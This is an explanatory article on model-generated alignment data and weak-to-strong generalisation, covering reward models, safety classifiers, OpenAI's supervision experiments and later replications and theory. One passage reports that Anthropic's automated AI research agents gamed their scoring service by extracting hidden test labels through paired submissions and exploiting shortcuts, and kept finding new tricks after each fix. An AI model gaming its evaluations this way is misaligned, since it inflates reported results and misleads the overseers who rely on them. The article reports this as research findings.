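# Model-generated training data for AI alignment and weak-to-strong generalisation

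## What model-generated alignment data are and why real data run short

Model-generated alignment data are training examples that an AI model has wholly or partly written or labelled, and that developers use to make a model behave as they intend. They are one kind of synthetic data. *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) applies that term to anything that algorithms, generative models or simulations produce in place of people. For language models, the term usually refers more narrowly to examples whose inputs, responses or labels came from another model, called the generator.

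A chatbot's training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller alignment dataset, which contains examples of the behaviour they want. The simplest example is a demonstration, which is a request with a good response. A preference pair has one request, two responses and a judgement of which response is better. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi, and the first three records below adapt that example. The scores are invented.

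| Kind of record | Input | Response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | "Can you help me hack into my neighbor's wifi?" | A refusal that mentions the neighbour's privacy | None: the response is itself the target |
| Preference pair | The same request | A: the refusal. B: the name of an app for breaking in | A is less harmful |
| Reward model's output | The same request | A, then B | Scores of 2 and −1 |
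| Safety classifier's training example | "I will kill you" | None | Violence |

Developers train a reward model on many pairs of responses until it tends to give a higher numerical score to the response that people preferred. In the usual formulation, the probability that a judge prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores −1, the predicted probability is about 95%. The reward model can then score any number of new responses, and developers use these scores as the reward when they train the chatbot further by reinforcement learning.

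A safety classifier, which many papers call a guardrail, works alongside the chatbot and judges whether an input or output breaks a policy. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes one that OpenAI built for its own services. It covers sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate labels for the most severe forms of the first three. Labelling is difficult because it depends on context. "I will kill you" counts as violence, but the same line in a novel may be acceptable, and the policy permits quoting a hateful remark to comment on it. Permitted examples that closely resemble forbidden ones are called hard negatives. A classifier trained on too few of them tends to have a high false-positive rate, meaning that it wrongly flags a large share of permitted content.

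### Origins in 2022

Two papers of December 2022 established much of the method. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wanted to replace most of the human writing in instruction data, which they considered expensive and too concentrated on popular language-processing tasks. They wrote 175 seed tasks by hand. They then prompted GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, with eight instructions at a time, six from the human set and two that it had generated earlier, and it generated new instructions with inputs and answers. A filter dropped any instruction whose wording was too close to one already in the pool. This process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.

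Wang and colleagues tested the tuned GPT-3 on 119 tasks from an existing benchmark. Tuning raised its score for overlap with the reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9, while an OpenAI model trained on human annotations scored 40.8. Yet one author checked 200 of the generated instances and found that only 54% were valid in every field. Untuned GPT-3 had mostly produced irrelevant repetition, and Wang and colleagues suggest that even flawed answers in the right format gave useful guidance. Errors may do more harm in safety data, where a wrong label can teach the behaviour that developers want to prevent.

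Bai and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic used model-written data to train a model to avoid harmful answers, without anyone labelling answers as harmful or harmless. A model that already followed instructions answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised each answer under one of 16 written principles and rewrote it, and the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites. This new model gave two answers to each prompt. Another model, given one of 16 principles for comparing answers, estimated the probability that each was the less harmful. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train the fine-tuned model further by reinforcement learning.

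Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human harmlessness labels. The paper makes fairly clear that the comparison is imperfect, because the workers' instructions had changed. When the human labels were collected, workers simply chose the more harmless answer, which often rewarded evasion. The workers who compared the final models were told to prefer answers that were not evasive. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the new instructions rather than the model's labels.

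Both techniques spread, and *SpecAlign* (2026) lists self-critique, AI-generated labels and large synthetic collections such as UltraFeedback among the ways developers now meet the demand for preference data.

### Inputs, responses and labels

A model can supply any or all of the input, the response and the label. In the older kind of human-feedback data, a crowdworker wrote the prompt, a model wrote two responses and the crowdworker chose between them. *Self-Instruct* had GPT-3 write both inputs and responses. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reversed the usual order by taking human-written web documents as the responses and having a model write instructions that they would answer well. The model then selected the best of the resulting examples.

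The distinction between inputs, responses and labels matters because errors in each have different effects. A poor input may be a question that no user would ask, which wastes a training example. A poor response gives the student model something bad to imitate. A wrong label is worse in one respect, because the reward model or classifier trained on it can repeat the mistake in later judgements.

A composite dataset mixes synthetic data with data that people wrote or labelled. *Constitutional AI*, for example, used 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harm, of which people wrote 42,496 and a model wrote 140,335. Its reward model learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by a model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people. A model wrote about 77% of the harmful prompts and all of the responses, but supplied only 57% of the labels. Calling this dataset "partly synthetic"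 is accurate but not very informative, because it omits these proportions and the fact that the human labels all concerned helpfulness.

### Why real examples are scarce

Most of what people type into a chatbot is harmless. When Markov and colleagues sampled user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

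Suppose that 0.01% of conversations, or one in 10,000, break some policy and that a developer draws 1,000,000 conversations at random. The expected number of violations is 100, with a standard deviation of about 10, and reviewers would have to read all million conversations to find them. If the policy covers ten equally common kinds of violation, the sample would contain only about ten examples of each, and fewer would be left for training once some were set aside for testing.

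A detector that caught 99 of the 100 violations, with a false-positive rate of 1%, would also flag about 9,999 permitted conversations, and reviewers would still have to separate the two. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for rare diseases. Markov and colleagues did better with active learning, which uses the current classifier to select samples with high or uncertain scores for human review. This captured up to 22 times as many undesired samples. But active learning needs an initial classifier, which does not exist for a new policy.

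A new policy may have no labelled past cases. For some categories, Markov and colleagues generated the first examples with GPT-3, using templates that specified details such as the narrator, the type of text and the quality of writing. People labelled the output, and the team used it to build the first classifier and train annotators. Later, when the team had plenty of good labelled data, they added twice as many generated examples as the existing training set contained, with labels inferred from the prompts, and performance fell. They suspected that noise in the synthetic data was the cause. The value of generated examples seems to depend a good deal on how much real data a developer already has.

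Google researchers also use generated text to search for real examples. *SYNAPSE-G* (Tavakkol, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in industrial use that checks content against a large number of abuse policies, many of which started with few or no labelled examples. A model writes sample violations. The system converts these and a large stock of unlabelled real text into numerical form, placing passages of similar meaning close together, and then selects the real passages nearest to the samples. People or a model label those passages, and a classifier trains on the enlarged set.

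In one test, the method had to find comments about transgender people in a public collection of 39,565 comments annotated for hate speech. Only 19 of 1,000 generated comments matched the target, and those 19 were used as seeds. The method still found real positives better than its baselines did, which is encouraging with so few seeds. However, 6.5% of the real comments were positives, 650 times the rate of one in 10,000, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method would find the rarest violations.

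Some examples are too dangerous or too private to collect. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The agency could not release classified information, and the company had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated hundreds of test cases from example prompts that the agency provided. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 test cases and 96% accuracy. Anthropic describes the generated prompts as an evaluation set, whereas Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that they were used to both train and test the classifier. If the training and test prompts came from the same source, the test would be easier. In either case, success on generated prompts does not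 show how well the classifier performs on real users' conversations.

Expert judgement is scarce too. According to Liu and colleagues, human annotation for alignment can be prohibitively expensive at scale, and ordinary crowdworkers cannot replace specialists on medical or weapons questions. OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians for its work on mental health, and the psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed just over 1,800 model responses, whereas training from human feedback typically uses tens of thousands of labels. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so even expert review does not guarantee a single right answer.

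The shortage is hardest to fix for work that people may be unable to judge at all. Bai and colleagues note that AI systems already perform some tasks at or above human level, and they offer supervision by other AI systems as one possible response. They add that the supervisor's ability must keep pace with that of the model it supervises, and that the supervisor must itself remain aligned. Generating more examples meets neither condition, because it does not supply trustworthy judgement. Mathematics and code are partial exceptions, since a program can often check a proof or run the code, but no comparable test can tell whether a long piece of advice is wise. Some researchers therefore study weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model performs better than the weaker supervisor whose labels it learned from.

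### The finite stock of human text

Discussions of synthetic data often cite a different shortage, of pretraining text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is roughly 0.8 of an English word. They were 80% confident that language models would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032. Such dates are uncertain. The same research group, Epoch AI, had predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024.

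Newer web pages are also less likely to be written by humans. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) ran an automatic detector on almost half a million English-language pages from the past five years. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was more than a third. The detector makes mistakes, but it flagged only about 1% of .com pages in 2021, so error alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

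This is a problem of volume, but alignment datasets are small. The 318,127 comparisons used to train *Constitutional AI*'s reward model are negligible beside 300 trillion tokens of text. Doubling the world's text would still not give a developer labelled violations of a policy written last month, or a judge capable of assessing superhuman work.

### Three kinds of drift

Generated data can fill these gaps but still differ from the real cases they stand for, a problem known as synthetic-data drift. The examples may differ from the start, as when synthetic preferences miss the nuance of human judgement. Rare cases may disappear as models train on earlier models' output over several generations, which is often how model collapse begins. A student model may also acquire traits from the generator that its developers never meant to pass on.

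## OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments and what followed

A supervisor that is worse at a task than its student will get some labels wrong, and the student may learn those mistakes along with the task. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much this happens. They wanted to prepare for supervising models more capable than people. Their example is an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no person could reliably check for safety or for faithfulness to the user's instructions. To study the problem with existing models, they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman assistant.

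There was some reason to expect the strong model to do more than imitate its weak supervisor. A model that can write complicated code probably already represents internally whether a piece of code does what the user asked. If so, the weak labels only have to indicate which of the many distinctions the model can already draw is relevant, rather than teach it a new skill.

### The design and its measure

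The experiment has four steps, which Burns and colleagues repeated for each task and each pair of models:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on examples with true labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labelled a second set of examples, which it had not seen in training.
3. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model on those labels. This is the strong student, and its training includes no true labels.
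4. They fine-tuned another copy of the same large model on true labels. Its performance is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

They then tested all three models on further examples with true labels. The measure that compares them is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor has an accuracy of 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. PGR is 0 when the student matches its supervisor, 1 when it matches the ceiling, and negative when it does worse than its supervisor.

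Because PGR is a ratio, the same improvement can give a high or low score depending on the ceiling. A student that beats its supervisor by two points has a PGR of 0.5 if the ceiling is four points above the supervisor, but only 0.1 if it is 20 points above. The measure also needs true labels, both to train the ceiling model and to test all three models, and nobody would have these for work that people cannot judge. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against true labels many times during development. To avoid tuning the methods to the test, they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end.

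### Results on language, chess and reward modelling

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained. The largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. (A "GPT-2-level" supervisor in this work is a small member of the family, not GPT-2 itself.)

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. Burns and colleagues turned each into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50%. In the chess task, the model had to give the best first move in a puzzle. In the reward-modelling task, it had to predict which of two responses a human labeller had preferred. This task used OpenAI's data for training ChatGPT's reward models.

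| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student | Addition that helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% across some small gaps | PGR falls | Bootstrapping |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Little benefit | Extra training on the text of the responses |

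Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, but a student could beat its supervisor without gaining from the supervisor's labels. On chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same large model with no fine-tuning.

Reward modelling, the task closest to how developers align chatbots, had the poorest results. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training from human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They partly remedied the problem by training the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without showing it which responses people preferred, before training it on the weak labels. This raised PGR by roughly 10–20 percentage points. However, some of those responses may have come from people or stronger models, so the extra text could have given the student information that a weak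 supervisor could not supply.

The reward-modelling test measured how often the reward model agreed with human preferences, but the team did not take the next step towards alignment, which is to use the model to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. This training can teach a chatbot to produce exactly the responses that the reward model overrates, so a few errors may matter more than the accuracy figure suggests.

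### The confidence loss

Training on weak labels rewards the student for imitating its supervisor. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible student would copy the supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this in the reward-modelling task. Where the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on true labels rose and then began to fall during its first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires true labels.

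Their main remedy was to add a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The new term strengthens the student's own predictions, including those that contradict the supervisor:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) is the probability the student gives to "yes" on example x, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability. f̂_t(x) is the student's prediction, rounded to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty for predictions that differ from their target. The weight α sets how much the student's own prediction counts.

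The formula is equivalent to training the student towards a blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose that the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.9, and t is 0.5. Plain training would push the student towards 0.3, and so towards changing its answer. With α at 0.75, the student's 0.9 counts as 1 because it is above t, so the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825 and the student can keep answering "yes". It can also keep its answer when it is wrong and the supervisor is right, so the method helps only where the student's answer tends to be better than the supervisor's.

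Two details reduce this risk. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the weak labels have the most influence at the start. The threshold t also changes so that exactly half of each batch of examples counts as "yes". This stops the student from drifting towards giving the same answer every time, but it relies on knowing that the true answers are evenly balanced. Burns and colleagues consider it practical only for tasks with a small number of possible labels, which excludes most chatbot tasks.

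For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. According to the paper's introduction, plain training with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovers about half of the gap, so the starting point depends on which summary one uses. The loss slightly harmed smaller students, and on some datasets it helped little or reduced performance. As intended, students trained with it copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

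### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

On chess puzzles, PGR was high when the two models were close in size and low when they were far apart. This suggested crossing a large gap in several small steps, a method called bootstrapping. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for an even larger one, and so on up to the final student. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models and a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles at each step.

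Accuracy then kept rising with the size of the student, whereas under direct supervision it had levelled off. The gains on language tasks were small, and there were none on reward modelling. This is roughly as expected, because PGR on those tasks had not fallen as the gap widened, so there was little to gain from shorter steps. Nvidia later used a related iterative procedure for its Nemotron-4 models, in which each aligned model generated data for the next.

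### Why a student can outperform its teacher

It is still not fully clear why a student can do better than the labels it learned from. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) distinguish two effects in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In pseudolabel correction, the student correctly answers examples that the teacher labelled wrongly, and in coverage expansion, it correctly answers examples that the teacher did not label.

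Their example is a very crude teacher for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words could give all the weight to these two words, reproduce the rule exactly and learn nothing else. But suppose the student works from a pretrained representation, in which reviews with similar meanings lie close together. If it copied a wrong label on one review, it would also tend to get similar reviews wrong, including many that the teacher had labelled correctly, so it would fit the labels less well overall.

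Lang and colleagues turn this into two conditions. The first is robustness, which means that the student must usually give the same answer to an example and its neighbours, which here are paraphrases. The second is expansion. For correction, any sizeable subset that makes up a share p of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours that make up more than c · p of the wrongly labelled ones, where c measures the strength of the expansion.

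Let α now stand for the teacher's error rate on one class of examples, and e for the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher's labels. For a student that is perfectly robust, and provided that e is not too large, their bound reduces to:

student's true error ≤ e + α(1 − 3c/2)

Without the expansion condition, the only guarantee is that the student's error is at most e + α. The new bound is lower than the teacher's error rate whenever e is less than 1.5 · c · α. With strong expansion, the student can therefore disagree with its teacher and still be more accurate.

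The test used a public dataset of film reviews and a simple classifier built on a pretrained representation. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs, and the upper limits come from a somewhat tighter version of the bound.

| True class of review | Teacher's error (α) | Measured expansion (c) | Student's disagreement with teacher (e) | Upper limit on student's error | Student's actual error |
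|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.848 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.497 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

For negative reviews, 1.5 · c · α is about 14%, more than the 12% disagreement, and the student corrected many of the teacher's errors. For positive reviews it is about 25%, less than the 29% disagreement, and the student did slightly worse than the teacher. The theory distinguished the two cases, which is a good sign for it. But the experiment used one dataset and a two-word rule, and the method for measuring expansion is a heuristic that can miss the worst case.

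Coverage expansion has similar conditions. The student must fit the teacher's labels well and be robust on the unlabelled examples. Groups of unlabelled examples must also have enough neighbours among both the correctly and the incorrectly labelled examples. On reviews the teacher had left unlabelled, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, much better than guessing.

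Those unlabelled reviews were not necessarily harder, since most would just have lacked the two words. Generalisation to harder cases looks less promising. In a separate chess experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy puzzles only. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than models that had not been fine-tuned. This matters for alignment because people can probably label the easy cases but not the hard ones.

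Burns and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the student's internal activations. On some language tasks, a probe trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy, against 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on true ones, accuracy rose to 78%. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had apparently made the correct distinction easier to find in the model's activations. This supports the idea that weak supervision draws out knowledge the student already has.

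### Limits on the possible gain

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask how much better than its teacher a student can become. They use a distance d, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. Their result for classification is:

d(truth, teacher) − C·√d(teacher, student) ≤ d(truth, student) ≤ d(truth, teacher) + C·√d(teacher, student)

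C is a positive constant. The left-hand side shows that the student's error cannot fall far below the teacher's unless the two disagree substantially. But training on weak labels means reducing that disagreement, and if it reached zero, the student would have exactly the teacher's error. The right-hand side limits the student's error but does not guarantee any improvement over the teacher. The result explains this tension, but because it does not specify the size of C, it does not give a maximum PGR for a particular pair of models.

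Yao and colleagues found the same tension in experiments with small open models and a set of harmlessness comparisons associated with *Constitutional AI*. The longer they trained the students on weak labels, the closer the students' accuracy came to the teacher's. The accuracy of the largest student, GPT-2-XL, eventually fell below the 90.95% of its much smaller teacher.

They derive a similar bound for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A student that closely imitates a badly calibrated teacher will also be badly calibrated. This would be a practical problem for a safety classifier, because developers block content that scores above a threshold, which is hard to set if the scores do not reflect the real chance of a violation.

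Under stronger assumptions, Yao and colleagues prove that in a regression setting the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount the two disagree. The proof assumes that the student can represent the true answer exactly and that any average of two functions it could learn is also one it could learn. The second assumption holds if developers train only a model's last linear layer, but not necessarily if they fine-tune the whole network.

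### Two differences from supervising a superhuman model

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment differs from the problem it models in two important ways, both of which could make the results look too good.

One difference between the experiment and the future problem is how easily the student can imitate its supervisor. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Such a model could easily learn to answer as a human judge would, mistakes included. The strong students in the experiment had no comparable preparation for imitating a small language model. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. In early tests with artificial mistakes, students also generalised better when the mistakes were harder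 to imitate. Human mistakes may be much easier for a future model to learn than the small model's mistakes were for these students.

The other is pretraining leakage, meaning that the student's pretraining data already contained human-level performance on many of the tasks. The data probably included science questions like those in one of the language datasets, and did include chess games by fairly strong players. The weak labels may therefore have drawn out abilities that people had already demonstrated in the pretraining data. Human text would contain no such examples of superhuman abilities, which might be harder to elicit. The team found that a prompt with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning for the largest models on many language tasks, which suggests that much of the relevant knowledge was easy to elicit.

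An experiment with images avoids this second problem. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, and the students had learned from unlabelled images. The stronger student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true ones, a PGR of 41.5%. Elicitation can therefore work without leaked labels, though the experiment still tested object recognition, which people do well.

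### An independent replication and three safety-related tasks

The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with public models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. On four of the 25 datasets it tried, all the models were almost perfect, so there was no gap to recover. PGR was positive on all 21 others. This is good evidence that the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's private models.

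The improvements were harder to reproduce. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but statistical tests gave only weak evidence of a general benefit (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). This is compatible with OpenAI's earlier result, because its large gains came from much bigger gaps between student and supervisor. EleutherAI also found no consistent benefit from having students relabel their own training data for a fresh copy of the model, or from removing the labels that conflicted most with the strong model's representation.

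EleutherAI concludes from the variation in results between datasets that developers need some labels that are more reliable than the weak supervisor's. Even if a student generalises in the right way, developers need these labels to verify that it did.

*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) brought the method closer to ordinary safety work, although it used very small, old models from the GPT-1 and GPT-2 series. In the safety task, models identified unsafe prompts in a composite dataset of 6,421 unsafe and 5,047 safe examples, including additional safe prompts supplied by ChatGPT. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, so the PGR was only 0.181.

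They then trained several supervisors on different samples of the data and combined their votes. This raised the supervisors' score to 0.731 and the student's to 0.754. PGR fell slightly, to 0.174, because the supervisors improved more than the student. The higher score matters more than the lower PGR to someone building a classifier.

In the toxicity task, models continued a piece of text and an automatic service scored the result, with lower scores being better. The average score was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. Ye and colleagues report a PGR of 0.373, but their own formula gives about 0.63 for these averages. The reported figure matches the share of the gap that remained, so it may be a slip. In the legal task, models judged whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question, and the student again improved on its supervisor.

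Only the toxicity task required models to generate text, although the study is presented as a step beyond binary classification. On safety, the student recovered less than a fifth of the performance gap, and in one published example both the student and its supervisor failed to recognise an unsafe prompt.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had made much faster progress on the problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a team of nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent worked in an isolated computing environment, where it could propose methods, write code and train models. The agents shared findings on a forum and exchanged code. They had no access to the true labels of the training or test data, but they could send predictions as often as they liked to a remote service that returned a PGR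 score.

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred, which is close to the reward-modelling task on which plain training had worked poorly at OpenAI. Some of the test data came from different datasets than the training data, to check whether methods worked outside the examples they were developed on.

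Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost roughly $18,000 in computation and model use, or about $22 per agent-hour.

The difference is very large, but the comparison is not quite even. The human baseline came from adjusting known methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and worked for far more hours. The researchers also helped by giving each agent a different broad idea to start from, which led to faster progress and a higher final score. Without this help, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own predictions.

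One method trained the student first on the half of the examples where the supervisor was most confident, then on all of them at a lower learning rate, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another, overlap density, selected examples whose weak labels fitted the student's internal representation, and reached 0.75. A third estimated where the supervisor was likely to be wrong, combined this with the untrained student's own preferences to produce corrected labels, and repeated the process as the student improved, reaching 0.78. A more elaborate method reached 0.93. It rewarded the student for giving the same verdict when the two responses appeared in the opposite order, which can be checked without labels.

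The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In the maths task, which required judging whether an answer was correct, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was often right. In the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, or grouped solutions by the model that had apparently written them, because some models were right more often. Agents extracted true labels from the scoring service by submitting both possible answers for one test example, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing which version scored higher. They also trained with many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one.

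None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues chose the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to game than maths or coding. They acknowledge that unlimited scoring had in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between methods. The figure of 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high.

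Entirely new tasks provide a better test. The researchers applied two of the methods developed on chat data to maths and coding, adjusting only the settings. The agents' best method worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on coding because it relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much poorer for code.

Wen and colleagues also tried the label-correcting method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system and a set of preferences about helpfulness. The largest improvement was 0.5 points, which was within the range of random variation. The method starts from the untrained model's preference between two responses, and on the production data this preference was too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that they did not elicit this preference well, since they asked the model to choose A or B without reasoning first.

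## Choosing data from which weak supervision can teach more

Most of the methods that Burns and colleagues tested change how a student learns from a fixed set of weak labels. Developers can also choose examples whose labels are more likely to teach the student something new. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) proposes choosing data by overlap density. This is the share of examples that contain both a simple pattern the weak supervisor can use and a harder one only the strong student can use. Anthropic's automated researchers later based one of their methods on this idea.

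### Easy and hard patterns

A pattern is any feature, or combination of features, that helps to predict the right label. Suppose, as in Lang and colleagues' example, that a weak model judges film reviews only by words such as "horrible" and "incredible". A strong model also represents what reviewers write about their own behaviour, but does not yet know that this is relevant to the task. Three negative reviews show the difference:

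| Review | Patterns present | Weak model's label | What the label can teach the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Horrible acting." | Easy only | Negative, reliably | That "horrible" is a bad sign, which the weak model already knew |
| "I kept checking my watch." | Hard only | A guess | Nothing reliable |
| "Horrible. I kept checking my watch." | Both (overlap) | Negative, reliably | That checking a watch is a bad sign |

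If the weak model guesses on hard-only reviews, it will label about half of those that mention a watch as positive, and the student will learn no connection between watches and sentiment. In the overlap reviews, the easy word lets the weak model assign the correct label, and the student sees the watch alongside that label. After enough of these reviews, the student can correctly classify one that mentions only the watch, which the weak model still cannot do.

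The student could also ignore the watch, because "horrible" already accounts for every label in the overlap reviews, so overlap makes it possible to learn the hard pattern but does not guarantee it.

### What the theory proves

Shin and colleagues assume that every example divides into easy and hard features. They also assume that the weak model does not use the hard features and is therefore far less accurate on hard-only examples than on those with an easy pattern. Their theorem adapts Lang and colleagues' expansion condition, with c again measuring its strength. The adapted condition requires the correctly labelled overlap examples to have enough neighbours among the wrongly labelled hard-only ones. In the film example, reviews that contain "horrible" and mention a watch must lie close to many of the reviews that mention only the watch.

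For each class of example, the result is:

student's true error on hard-only examples ≤ d + ε − 2cε(1 − a − r)

Here ε is the weak model's error rate on hard-only examples, and d is the rate at which the student disagrees with the weak labels on those examples. The student's disagreement rate on the correctly labelled overlap examples is a, and r is the share of those overlap examples on which the student's answers are not stable between neighbours.

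Suppose ε is 40%, c is 0.8, and the student is perfectly stable and agrees with every correct overlap label. The limit is then d − 0.24. A student that corrects 80% of the wrong labels and copies all the others disagrees with its supervisor on 32% of hard-only examples, so its error is at most 8%. If it also overturns enough correct labels to raise d to 40%, the limit rises to 16%, still well below the supervisor's 40%.

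The paper's abstract describes the benefit as a function of overlap density, but density does not appear in this formula. It enters through a less formal argument that hard-only labels are too noisy to learn from, so only the overlap examples can teach the hard pattern, however large the whole dataset is. The theorem shows that overlap examples can help with hard-only ones when expansion is strong, but it does not give the number a developer needs.

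Later theory supports the assumption about weak models in one simplified setting. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that a weak model, in this case a linear convolutional network, is wrong exactly half the time on hard-only data, while a suitable strong network can classify every example correctly. The difference between weak and strong language models is unlikely to be this sharp in practice.

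### Detecting overlap

No label marks an example as easy, hard or both, so Shin and colleagues estimate this in two steps:

1. They sort the examples by the weak model's confidence in its own label. A standard statistical method finds the point at which the scores change most clearly, and the algorithm treats everything below it as hard-only.
2. They compare each remaining example with all the hard-only ones and record its greatest similarity to any of them. The same method sets a second threshold. Examples above it count as overlap, and those below it count as easy-only.

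In the language-model experiments, similarity is the absolute cosine between two examples' last-layer activations, a measure the team chose after trying several others. The supporting theorem assumes that each group of examples follows a normal distribution. Under that assumption, overlap examples score higher on average than easy-only ones, but mistakes become more likely as noise and the number of dimensions increase.

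Both steps can fail for reasons outside this model. A weak supervisor may be unsure because a question is ambiguous rather than hard. It may also be confidently wrong about a hard-only example. Such an example would pass the confidence test and closely resemble the hard-only group, so the algorithm would count it as overlap and keep the wrong label.

The detected shares varied widely between datasets. These are averages over 20 repetitions:

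| Dataset | Examples for the student | Easy only | Hard only | Overlap | Overlap share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 5,000 | 744 | 407 | 3,850 | 77% |
| Anthropic's human preference data | 5,000 | 296 | 2,729 | 1,976 | 40% |
| PAWS (sentence pairs that may be paraphrases) | 5,000 | 1,808 | 2,529 | 663 | 13% |

### Choosing between sources on a budget

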